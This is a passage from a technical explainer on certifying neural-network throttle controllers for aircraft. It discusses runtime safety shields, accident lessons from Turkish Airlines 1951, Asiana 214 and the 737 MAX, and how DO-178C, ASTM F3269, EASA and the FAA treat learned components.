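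A shield on a learned throttle therefore needs to cross-check its sensors rather than rely on each one to report its own faults. From 2006, Boeing fitted new 737s with an autothrottle that allowed landing mode only if the two radio heights differed by no more than 20 feet. On flight 1951 they differed by about 2,000 feet, but the aircraft was one of roughly 1,200 older ones that could not use the new software. The Dutch Safety Board also found in tests that the comparison didn't always prevent an unwanted landing mode, and that the newer autothrottle could act on heights that the altimeter had marked as unusable.

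Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but not which sensor is wrong. Refusing to enter landing mode is a safe response to a disagreement about height, but a throttle shield has no such neutral option, because every throttle position affects the speed. When the difference between airspeed readings is small, the shield could use the lower one to protect the minimum speed and the higher one to protect the maximum. But if the limits are 420 and 560 ft/s and the sensors read 415 and 565, the lower reading requires more thrust and the higher one requires less, so the shield needs a third source of airspeed data.

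A shield also works better if it uses different measurements from the controller. The airspeed readings on flight 1951 were correct throughout. The stall speed was about 105 knots, so a floor at 1.13 times that speed, the figure taken earlier from FAA guidance, would have been 119 knots. The aircraft slowed through 119 knots about six seconds before the stall warning. A shield that monitored airspeed and could override landing mode would have opened the throttles by then at the latest, regardless of the radio altimeter reading.

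### What the failure reports missed

Boeing had known about such events for years. In 2004 its safety board discussed two cases in which landing mode had come on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and concluded that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. Experience seemed to support this conclusion. The Dutch Safety Board learned of six similar incidents around the time of the accident, two of them on the same aircraft in the two days before it. All six crews disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely.

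The reported failure rate was low. Boeing's figures list seven mistaken activations of landing mode in about 44 million flight hours from 1999 to 2008, or one in 6.3 million hours. But this failure can occur only during an approach. If an approach takes 5 minutes of a three-hour flight, the rate is one in 175,000 hours of approach. The Dutch Safety Board also suggests calculating such risks over the phase of flight in which the failure matters.

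Many faults also went unreported. Recorded data from the accident aircraft showed 148 wrong radio heights in 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few of them. The crews in the two earlier incidents did not enter the problem in the aircraft's log because it had not recurred on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground. An operator of a shielded throttle would get a better count if the software automatically recorded every sensor disagreement and every intervention.

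### A mode that did not control speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco too high. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the pilot tried to descend faster by selecting a mode called "flight level change". The aircraft was below the altitude selected on the control panel, so it began to climb instead. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and closed the throttles by hand. The autothrottle had no faulty sensor, but these actions put it into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed, and none of the three pilots watching noticed.

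NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the board's meeting on the accident, and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* fill in the last part of the flight:

| Height (ft) | Airspeed (knots) | Time to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | | | The pilot disconnects the autopilot |
| 1,400 | 170 | | The descent continues with the throttles closed |
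| 1,000 | 149 | | |
| 500 | 137 | 34 s | The aircraft reaches its correct approach speed, still slowing |
| 200 | 118 | | The crew becomes aware of the low speed |
| 90 | 110 | About 7 s | The instructor calls "speed" and adds thrust |
| | | 4 s | The stall warning starts |

(The Aviation Safety Network gives 134 knots at 500 feet. The table uses the NTSB's figure.)

The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. When a 777's autopilot is off, turning off both flight directors (the steering-cue displays) returns the autothrottle to speed control. The pilots turned off each flight director, but the two were never off at the same time. If both had been off together, even for a moment, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots and the outcome would have been different.

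Asiana and the NTSB disagreed about how much to blame the design. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reports that Asiana called it flawed and confusing, and notes that 777s had used automatic throttles for 18 years. The NTSB put the crew's errors first, including poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It said the automation's complexity, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described inadequately, contributed to the crash. Its full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), called for a simpler design as well as better training.

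Mode displays were a weakness on flight 1951 too. The word RETARD appeared in front of both pilots, but Dekker (2023) points out in a human-factors report for the Dutch Safety Board that no cockpit indication was unique to landing mode. The Dutch investigators also cite research showing that pilots do not actively look at mode displays.

A shielded throttle adds modes of its own, since the network, the shield or the pilot may be in control, and the shield may be protecting the airspeed or not. The crew has to know which of these applies. So do the people writing the requirements. The formulas given earlier for the speed rule begin with "engaged →", so they demand nothing when the system is not engaged. If engineers count HOLD as not engaged, flight 214 satisfies those formulas all the way to the seawall. A formula that closes this gap is

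G ( airborne ∧ ¬protecting ∧ V_t < V_lo → F_[0,1] alert )

The specification requires an alert within one second whenever the airspeed is below V_lo and no system is protecting it. With V_lo set 5 knots below the approach speed, the alert would have sounded about 29 seconds before impact. But it would also sound in normal landings, when pilots let the speed fall just above the runway. An exception below 50 feet would prevent these unwanted alerts, but it would depend on the radio altimeter, the instrument that failed on flight 1951.

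The 777 had a low-speed alert, but it was designed for cruising flight. The NTSB suggested that an alert for approaches may need to account for airspeed, altitude and engine response time, which is close to the idea of a safe set. At 500 feet, flight 214 was descending at 1,200 feet per minute. At that rate, an aircraft whose engines take 10 seconds to reach full power loses 200 feet in that time. An alert based on airspeed alone would treat the same speed as equally urgent at 1,000 feet and at 100 feet.

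### Limits on the shield's authority

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which was meant to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. It did so by moving the horizontal stabilizer, which strongly affects pitch. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor was faulty and read far too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control.

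Boeing's redesign of MCAS compares the readings of the two angle-of-attack sensors. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so that the pilots can always counter it with the control column. These limits still help if the sensor comparison fails.

A throttle shield's authority can't simply be cut in the same way, because protecting the minimum speed may take full throttle. A backup that opened the throttle to only 60 percent let the example aircraft fall below its speed floor. Limiting how long the shield can act is more practical. Suppose a false low speed reading makes the shield open the throttle fully while the example aircraft is in steady flight. After 10 seconds the aircraft has gained about 32 ft/s, or 19 knots. If the shield must then alert the crew and stop unless a second source confirms the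 low speed, the error stays small, provided the aircraft was well below its maximum speed.

A shield needs a tighter limit on closing the throttle. The example aircraft needs 43 percent throttle for steady level flight. A shield that may never go below that setting cannot slow the aircraft towards a stall in level flight, however wrong its sensor is. But it also can't correct a real overspeed. It can only stop the aircraft from accelerating, so something else has to slow it down. In a climb the steady setting is higher, so the limit would have to change with the flight path.

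Pilots also need a way to override the automation. When the first officer of flight 1951 pushed the throttles forward, the autothrottle moved them back as soon as the push stopped. A shield could treat any firm manual movement of the throttles as a command to disconnect. Flight 214 shows that it must then make clear that speed is no longer under automatic control.

### Waiting until the last moment

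The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is a shield with a human pilot as the controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a standard recovery, rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot. This resembles the backup-set method, with the recovery as the backup.

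Auto GCAS has to act late. An F-16 flying at 700 ft/s in a 30-degree dive loses about 500 feet in a 5 g pull-up. For each second earlier that the system acts, the recovery starts 350 feet higher, and a fighter pilot may be using that height on purpose. Its designers therefore ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues put safety first instead. The Auto GCAS ranking makes sense for a system that pilots can override, because they will soon switch off one that interrupts normal flying, and it will then no longer prevent collisions.

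AFRL, the laboratory behind Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since it entered service on F-16s in 2014. The latest confirmed save in that count was in July 2020. The total may well be higher now, since *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) shows technicians still maintaining its components in March 2026. Defence Blog reported in 2020 that more than 600 F-16s carried the system.

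These saves are the strongest evidence that a shield can work outside a test programme, because they happened in unplanned emergencies during ordinary service. But the count doesn't include false activations, crashes that the system failed to prevent or hours flown, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported that an Air Force test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found after the system entered service.

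How often a throttle shield activates falsely depends heavily on its margin above the speed floor. Suppose a controller flies 10 ft/s above the floor on average, and gusts cause normally distributed variation in airspeed with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s. A shield that activates at 8 ft/s above the floor would be active for a quarter of the flight, while one that activates at 1.5 ft/s would be active for about 0.2 percent. The 1.5 ft/s margin is exactly what the example aircraft needs to recover from idle, so it leaves no allowance for a slow engine or a sensor error.

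Even rare false activations can outnumber the needed ones. If a shield is needed once in a million flight hours and activates by mistake once in a thousand hours, crews will see about a thousand false activations for each needed one, and would have good reason to assume that the next one is false too. On flight 1951, the faulty altimeter set off the landing-gear warning several times during the descent. The captain remarked on the radio altimeter, and the crew continued the approach.

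## Aviation safety rules and runtime monitors

Boeing's safety board decided in 2004 that mistaken landing modes were not a safety problem, partly because it relied on pilots to catch them. Manufacturers may still rely on pilots, but the FAA now expects them to justify doing so. The rules behind that expectation also determine how much evidence a throttle controller needs, and whether a shield could reduce the evidence required for a learned one.

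### Severity and probability

§ 25.1309 in the US and CS 25.1309 in Europe apply to almost every system on a large aeroplane. They don't cover the way the aircraft itself stalls, for example, but they do cover its stall warning, and they would cover a throttle shield. Both rules deal in failure conditions, meaning the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, sets a limit for each class of severity:

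| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

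The International Federation of Airworthiness explains why a failure condition that could cause a fatal accident may occur at most once in a billion hours. The target for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 such conditions, so each is allowed one hundredth of the total. The FAA uses these figures as guidelines. It may accept a calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic condition, but a calculation alone generally isn't enough, because its inputs are uncertain.

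A single failure must also not cause a catastrophic condition, and failures that share a cause count as one. If a network and its shield read the same airspeed sensor, and a wrong reading could make both fail, the design breaks this rule even if the sensor rarely fails.

### An undetected loss of speed control on approach

A learned throttle might leave the engines at idle after the aircraft has slowed to its approach speed. If nobody notices, the aircraft stalls close to the ground, as happened on flight 1951. The FAA counts two or more deaths as multiple fatalities, so this failure condition is catastrophic. If the system alerts the crew at once and they take over the throttles, the failure adds to their workload, and its severity class is probably minor or major. The class therefore depends on whether the crew will detect the failure in time.

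To rely on the crew, a manufacturer has to verify three things: the aircraft gives the warning in every relevant situation, pilots will recognise it, and they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so a manufacturer can't assume that pilots miss one warning in 100 and multiply the failure rate by 0.01. If the analysis can't treat the crew's response as reliable, the design has to change. The second condition would have been hard to verify for the landing mode on flight 1951, because no cockpit indication was unique to that mode.

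The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is an average over the whole flight, but this failure matters only on approach. For the five-minute approach and three-hour flight assumed earlier, the limit allows a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour during the approach.

A shield adds the possibility of a latent failure, one that nobody detects when it happens. A broken shield makes no difference to a normal flight, so it could stay broken for weeks. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the amendment that brought the US rule close to the European one, limits this risk. It applies when two failures together are catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. For a throttle and its shield, the manufacturer would have to show that

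- further protection against failures is impractical;
- with the shield already broken, the remaining failures would cause the catastrophe at a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- the probability that the shield is broken at any given time is at most 1 in 1,000.

The two numerical limits multiply to 10⁻⁸, ten times too high for a catastrophic condition, so one of the two figures has to be at most a tenth of its own limit. Testing the shield before every flight, for instance by feeding it a false low airspeed and checking its command, would prevent a fault from staying hidden for longer than one flight.

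These calculations work for failures such as a broken chip. The FAA separates failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. If a network closes the throttle because its training never covered some situation, that is an error, and it will recur in that situation on every aircraft that carries the network. The F-16 policy's 8 failed runs out of 20 therefore can't be used as a component failure rate in the calculations. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers limit errors by matching the rigour of its development to the worst effect an error could have.

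### From a hazard to a design assurance level

Two documents from the engineering society SAE describe how to choose that rigour. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A covers the methods of safety assessment. For a throttle, the work goes roughly like this:

1. A functional hazard assessment lists the ways speed control can fail, with and without a warning, and gives each a severity class.
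2. A preliminary safety assessment works out which parts would have to go wrong together to cause each failure condition. It gives each part a failure rate to meet and a design assurance level (DAL).
3. A common cause analysis looks for anything that could defeat several supposedly independent parts at once.
4. A final assessment checks the finished design against all of this.

For software, the level determines how many objectives of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, the developers have to meet:

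| DAL | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An undetected loss of speed control on approach is catastrophic, so if nothing else could prevent it, the throttle software is level A. Developers then have to trace every piece of code to a requirement, test every requirement, and measure how much of the code those tests exercised (structural coverage).

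The 737's landing mode comes on only when four conditions are all true. Level A coverage of this logic takes five tests, one with all four conditions true and one with each of them false in turn. The software on flight 1951 could have passed all five, because it did what its designers intended for the height it received. DO-178C checks software against its requirements, so bad requirements have to be found in the safety assessment.

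DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The notation must have an exact meaning, the method must never report a false property as true, and the developers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the real computer. To use a proof about source code in place of tests on the compiled program, they must also show that compiling preserved the property. A proof that a Simplex switch keeps the aircraft in its safe set could replace some reviews and tests in this way. Developers would have to measure the engine to justify one of the proof's assumptions, the engine lag of 2 seconds in the earlier example.

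### Full coverage from one test

Structural coverage is meant to expose code that is not tied to any requirement. If the tests never reach a branch of the program, either a test is missing or the branch shouldn't be there. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes this as showing that software does what its requirements specify "and nothing else".

This coverage check fails on a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100 percent coverage. For example, a throttle network with two inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output has 4,417 parameters, and its program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative results to zero. Running it on one pair of airspeed and engine power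 values uses every parameter and every line. Coverage would be the same if the parameters were random, so it can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

The network's parameters determine the behaviour that matters. In the first layer alone, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of airspeed and engine power, and 64 lines can divide that plane into as many as 2,081 regions, only one of which is reached by any single test. Cofer adds that nothing in a network's code can be traced to a design intention, which removes another of DO-178C's main checks. In 2020 he proposed leaving unexpected behaviours in the network and using monitors to keep them from affecting the aircraft.

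### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM has turned that idea into a set of requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, covers aircraft that use a "complex function", meaning anything that hasn't been through accepted design assurance. The committee had drones in mind, but it allows for use on crewed aircraft. Four components surround the complex function:

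| Component | What it does | On a learned throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the others can trust | Compares airspeed with other measurements |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that will lead to an unsafe state | Predicts whether the speed will fall below the floor |
| Switch | Sends exactly one command onwards | Sends the network's throttle position or the backup's |
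| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | Backup controller |

The designer sets two limits. Crossing the outer one means the protection has failed, and crossing the inner one switches control to the backup. In the earlier Simplex example, the outer limit is the floor of 420 ft/s, and the inner limit for an engine at idle is about 421.8 ft/s. To place the inner limit, the designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The monitor must be able to switch to the backup and back again. The backup must have its command ready when the monitor selects it, and the switch must not cause a harmful jolt. Avoiding rapid switching and setting an acceptable false alarm rate are recommended but not required.

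A Simplex switch fits this description directly. The blended shield tested on the X-62A doesn't, because it always outputs a mixture of two commands. The committee expects users to adapt the architecture, so a designer could still argue for a blended version.

The designer must also calculate where the protection works and keep the aircraft inside that region. The formula is

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

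where each D_RF is the set of conditions in which the designer can assure one of the backups, and each D_M the same for one of the monitors. If a full-throttle backup works in climbs of up to 5 degrees and the monitor works only without ice on the wings, then the aircraft has protection in ice-free climbs of up to 5 degrees. Taken literally, the formula is too generous. A monitor that detects only excessive speed and a backup that only opens the throttle would count as coverage wherever both work, although together they would make an overspeed worse. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the draft more carefully. They require a monitor that can trigger a suitable backup at each operating point. Designers should therefore work out the coverage separately for each hazard.

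The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 replaced a first version from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. It names no authority that accepts it, and notes that there was no accepted formal guidance at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. FAA staff helped to write it, and one of them contributed its example of a learning autopilot. But the FAA's 2024 guidance on § 25.1309 lists ARP4754, ARP4761 and DO-178 among its industry documents, but not F3269. The FAA will consider other methods that applicants propose, so a manufacturer of large aeroplanes would have to argue for F3269 case by case.

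### Whether a shield lowers the network's level

F3269 requires its four components to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. Nagarajan and colleagues put this at the level the complex function would have needed without a shield. If an unshielded learned throttle would be level A, its monitor, switch and backup must all be level A. Engineers disagree about how far the network's own level can then fall.

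Conventional aviation rules already allow this kind of reduction in software level. Partitioning keeps programs on a shared computer from corrupting each other's memory or taking each other's processing time, so a program developed less rigorously can run beside a critical one. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, allowed monitored software to drop to the level that matches only the loss of its function. Under ARP4754B, if a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, one part can be level A and the other as low as C, or both can be B. By this argument, a level A shield could run beside a level C network, provided that the network's misbehavior has no worse than a major effect while the shield is working.

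F3269 goes further, since its complex function may have no assurance at all. Engineers could therefore retrain the network after approval with little or no new certification work, which is the attraction. Using an unassured function is easier to defend for a drone. In one example that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a cargo drone flies over unpopulated land and the backup ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, an option that an airliner on approach does not have.

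A design that places no trust in the network also conflicts with the ban on single failures. If the network could be wrong at any moment, one fault in the shield at that moment is enough to cause a stall. The designer needs either a second shield or a network good enough to count as a layer of protection, which is presumably why ARP4754B goes no lower than level C. The learning autopilot in F3269 has the pilot as a second backup, but the same standard's ground-collision example treats the pilot, who may be disoriented or incapacitated, as the unassured function. A manufacturer relying on the pilot would again have to meet the FAA's three tests.

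Cofer raised a more basic doubt about whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. In his demonstration, a network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. Its monitors estimated the same position using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, so they repeated much of the network's job. A throttle controller is easier to monitor, because a minimum speed is simpler to check than an image. But that minimum changes with weight, flaps, ice and load factor, and a monitor that tracks all of them needs more than a one-line formula. The backup also has to be a level A speed controller, and if it holds speed nearly as well as the network, the airline gains little from the network.

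Shared data can undermine the independence that any reduction depends on. Cofer's three monitors used different sensors, but the image processing also reset the satellite-based position, and the inertial monitor started from whichever of the other two estimates was better. An error from a bad image could therefore spread to all three. In F3269, the monitor and the backup both get their data from the input manager, so an error there reaches both. The input manager's checks would have to be good, because a simple range check could pass the radio height of −8 feet from flight 1951, since values near zero are normal on a runway.

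According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires a learned component to meet the full rigour of its assurance level, even when it is part of a larger system. That passage isn't about monitors, which the paper mentions elsewhere as a method under exploration, and it leaves open how a monitor might affect which level the component is assigned. The FAA didn't reduce the requirements either when it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small network that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots. But that network was level D, and the only lower level, E, has no objectives, so the case is weak evidence about whether a shield could lower a throttle controller from level A to level C.

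Even a successful argument would apply to only one failure condition at a time. A shield that enforces only the minimum speed does not stop the network from accelerating past the maximum. If the manufacturer classes that overspeed as hazardous and nothing else prevents it, the network stays at level B.

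## How authorities treat learned components

The usual checks on airborne software trace code to requirements. This doesn't work for a neural network, so EASA and the FAA both want new kinds of evidence for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products, whereas the FAA works out what evidence is needed with one applicant at a time.

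### EASA's AI levels

EASA (2026) classifies AI applications by how much they involve people. At level 1, the system helps a person gather information or make a decision. At level 2, it acts automatically while a person oversees it. At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A network that suggests throttle settings to the pilots on a display would be level 1. It would be level 2 if it moved the throttles while the pilots watched and could take over, and level 3 if it moved them on a drone that nobody was supervising. This scale is separate from the DAL.

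EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants developers to plan for training, alerts, override and recovery. On Flight 1951, none of the three pilots in the cockpit acted on the falling airspeed in time.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. For a learned component, EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. A network that finds other aircraft in camera images would go through it roughly like this:

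1. Engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the network. They also define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect images, check that these are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the network and verify it on the test images.
4. They convert the trained network into flight software and hardware and show that the conversion hasn't degraded its behaviour.
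5. They install it in the larger system and verify the whole against the original requirements.

The first three steps form one V, and the last two form the other. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, tolerate small disturbances and generalise to inputs that were not used in training.

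EASA wants a number for generalisation. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine extensive testing with theory. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, illustrates the theoretical part. With n independent tests, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with a probability of at most δ. For 10,000 independent images and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.2 percentage points.

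For a throttle, the same calculation should use the number of flights as the sample size, because each throttle decision affects the airspeed at the next one. Beirami and Islam's 20 flights per scenario give an ε of 27 points. An easy mistake is to treat the 12,000 throttle decisions in those flights as independent, which would give an ε of 1.1 points. Reducing ε to 1 point would take about 15,000 one-minute flights, or 250 hours of simulated flying. That is feasible, but the result would hold only for the conditions from which the simulator draws its flights.

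Converting a learned throttle policy to run on flight hardware takes more care than converting an image network. Engineers can check a converted image network by running it and the original on the same stored images. A converted throttle policy may differ slightly from the original at each step and so bring the aircraft to speeds that the stored data don't include. Engineers therefore have to repeat the whole test with the converted policy controlling the aircraft.

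Under EASA's framework, engineers and investigators also need technical explanations of the system's behaviour, while pilots need information they can use in the moment. For a shielded throttle, pilots could be shown the target speed and whether the network or the shield is in control. EASA also expects the system to record data for monitoring its safety in service and investigating accidents.

### Where the F-16 policy falls outside

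EASA's initial limits allow only offline supervised learning, and they exclude learned components that contain items at DAL A or B. "Offline" means all training takes place before use. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, such as the position of each aircraft in an image.

| Limit | A throttle policy like the F-16's | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI level 1 or 2 | Moves the throttle while a crew oversees it | Yes, but not without a crew |
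| Offline learning | Learns in a simulator, then stays frozen | Yes |
| Supervised learning | Learns from rewards, without right answers | No |
| Below DAL A and B | Could cause an undetected loss of speed control on approach | Only if other protection justifies level C |

The DAL limit applies to the item, not the whole system. A level A speed-control system could therefore contain a level C network, but only if the authority accepted the disputed argument that an independent shield lowers the network's level.

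EASA's data requirements are hard to apply to a throttle law trained with PPO. They include correct labels, but there is no table of correct throttle settings to take them from. PPO also generates its training data as it learns, and the data change whenever the policy does, so engineers can't approve the dataset before training starts.

A developer might try to get around this limit by training a second network to copy the policy, which would count as supervised learning. The policy's commands would be the labels, so the developer would still have to show that the original policy was correct. The copy would also make small errors that led it to speeds the original never reached, where it had no training examples. Copying a conventional speed controller avoids the doubtful labels, but the network then offers little beyond faster computation.

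Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, noted that EASA's guidance covered only supervised learning. They proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning based on how critical and autonomous the application is. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, lists aircraft examples such as visual landing guidance, radio frequency suggestions and automatic taxiing, but no speed controller for flight. The paper also notes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants away from machine learning and back towards systems that reason from explicit knowledge.

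### European rules in preparation

EASA can refer to the concept paper when it agrees requirements for a particular project, and applicants can use it to prepare until formal rules exist, but the paper is not law. EASA is developing those rules under task RMT.0742, which must also bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act.

EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb reports that it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. These are levels 1 and 2, so it would not cover a learned throttle controller on an unsupervised drone. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to specific areas of aviation, so a manufacturer of large aeroplanes doesn't yet know how they will fit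 with existing rules on, for example, speed control.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's planned framework now includes reinforcement learning, but EASA still has to finish the paper and then write the rule.

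*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's foreword and introduction, describes delegated oversight for level 3, in which an independent system takes over the work of a human supervisor. A shield does part of that work by monitoring the network's commands and intervening. But the throttle shields described so far accept any selected speed, while a human supervisor might also notice that the selected speed is wrong.

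Under the other idea, "net safety benefit", an AI function that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step. According to the post, this would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. An AI throttle whose undetected failure could crash an airliner on approach would therefore not qualify, even if it prevented many stalls in other situations.

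### Reward, simulator and policy

EASA's announcement names reinforcement learning without setting out the objectives for it. The F-16 policy shows what such objectives would need to cover.

In reinforcement learning, the reward does the job that labels do in supervised learning, so an error in it teaches the wrong behaviour. For example, if an aircraft has a minimum speed of 420 ft/s and a setpoint of 430 ft/s, Beirami and Islam's reward gives its bonus within 5 percent of the setpoint, from 408.5 to 451.5 ft/s. A policy that holds 415 ft/s earns the bonus at every step and loses only 0.035 for its speed error, although it is below the minimum. Tracing each term of the reward to a requirement would show that no term covers the minimum speed.

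Evidence about the reward helps engineers decide where the finished policy needs the most testing, because neither simulation nor the proof tools described earlier can yet cover every situation in which a throttle may operate. If engineers could verify the policy thoroughly enough, the reward arguably wouldn't matter. EASA leans this way on training in general, since it prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen network.

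The simulator supplies the training experience and usually most of the test flights. If both come from the same model, testing may not reveal an error in that model. For example, the reduced F-16 model's short settling times suggest that it may slow down far too quickly. A policy trained on it could learn to delay closing the throttle, and the delay would appear harmless in every test in that simulator.

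EASA's principle for AI-based tools could also apply to simulators. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal proof that it is fit for its job. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk. By analogy, engineers could train a policy in an unqualified simulator, but they would need better evidence for the simulator they use to verify it.

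Verification has to cover whole flights, because a sequence of individually reasonable commands can still bring the aircraft to an unsafe speed. According to the blog post, Proposed Issue 03 also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data. For a learned throttle policy, this would presumably mean computing commands while a conventional autothrottle controls the aircraft's speed. The recordings would show how the policy responds to real sensors and weather, but not how the aircraft's speed would have changed if its commands had been used.

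### ED-324/ARP6983

EASA and the FAA both rely on industry standards such as DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. A joint committee of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE has been working on a standard for machine learning since 2019. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, and will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management.

The basic unit in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025, slides on the seventh draft) is the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, treated "as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of a single piece. In the F-16 example, it would include the network and the code that divides airspeed by the setpoint. A hand-written shield would be outside the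 constituent and treated as conventional software.

This boundary lets developers keep using existing standards around the network. ARP4754B still governs the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C still governs the software that runs the trained model. The new standard covers the steps between these levels, from the constituent's requirements and data to the model's design, verification and transfer to flight hardware. Developers have to check the transfer above the level of individual software and hardware items, because a correct program on a working processor may still not reproduce the trained network.

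The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning models that don't adapt in service, at DAL C and below. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. The F-16 policy would be out of scope here too, because it wasn't trained by supervised learning. Its DAL would also rule it out unless a shield brought the level down to C.

The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is also a draft, with a target of 30 June 2027. Its title includes "considerations" and "gap analysis", so it will probably identify what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The standard's second issue is meant to fill those gaps, but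 the slides give no date for it.

### The FAA's project-by-project route

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI keeps existing certification processes where they work and adds new methods only where those processes clearly fall short. An applicant with a new kind of component negotiates an issue paper, which records a certification question for one project and how the applicant will answer it. The FAA wants to start with narrow, low-criticality functions and gain early experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

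The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The first approvals will go only to learned systems. The F-16 policy meets this condition because Beirami and Islam froze it, but the Citation's control law does not because it kept adjusting its model in flight. Adaptive conformal prediction is harder to classify because it would keep updating a shield's error margin in flight while the network stayed fixed. An authority might treat it as learning or as an ordinary adaptive calculation.

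Collins Aerospace took this route with its level D cruise-altitude network, which replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it because the risk was low, since the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The company submitted a white paper that described

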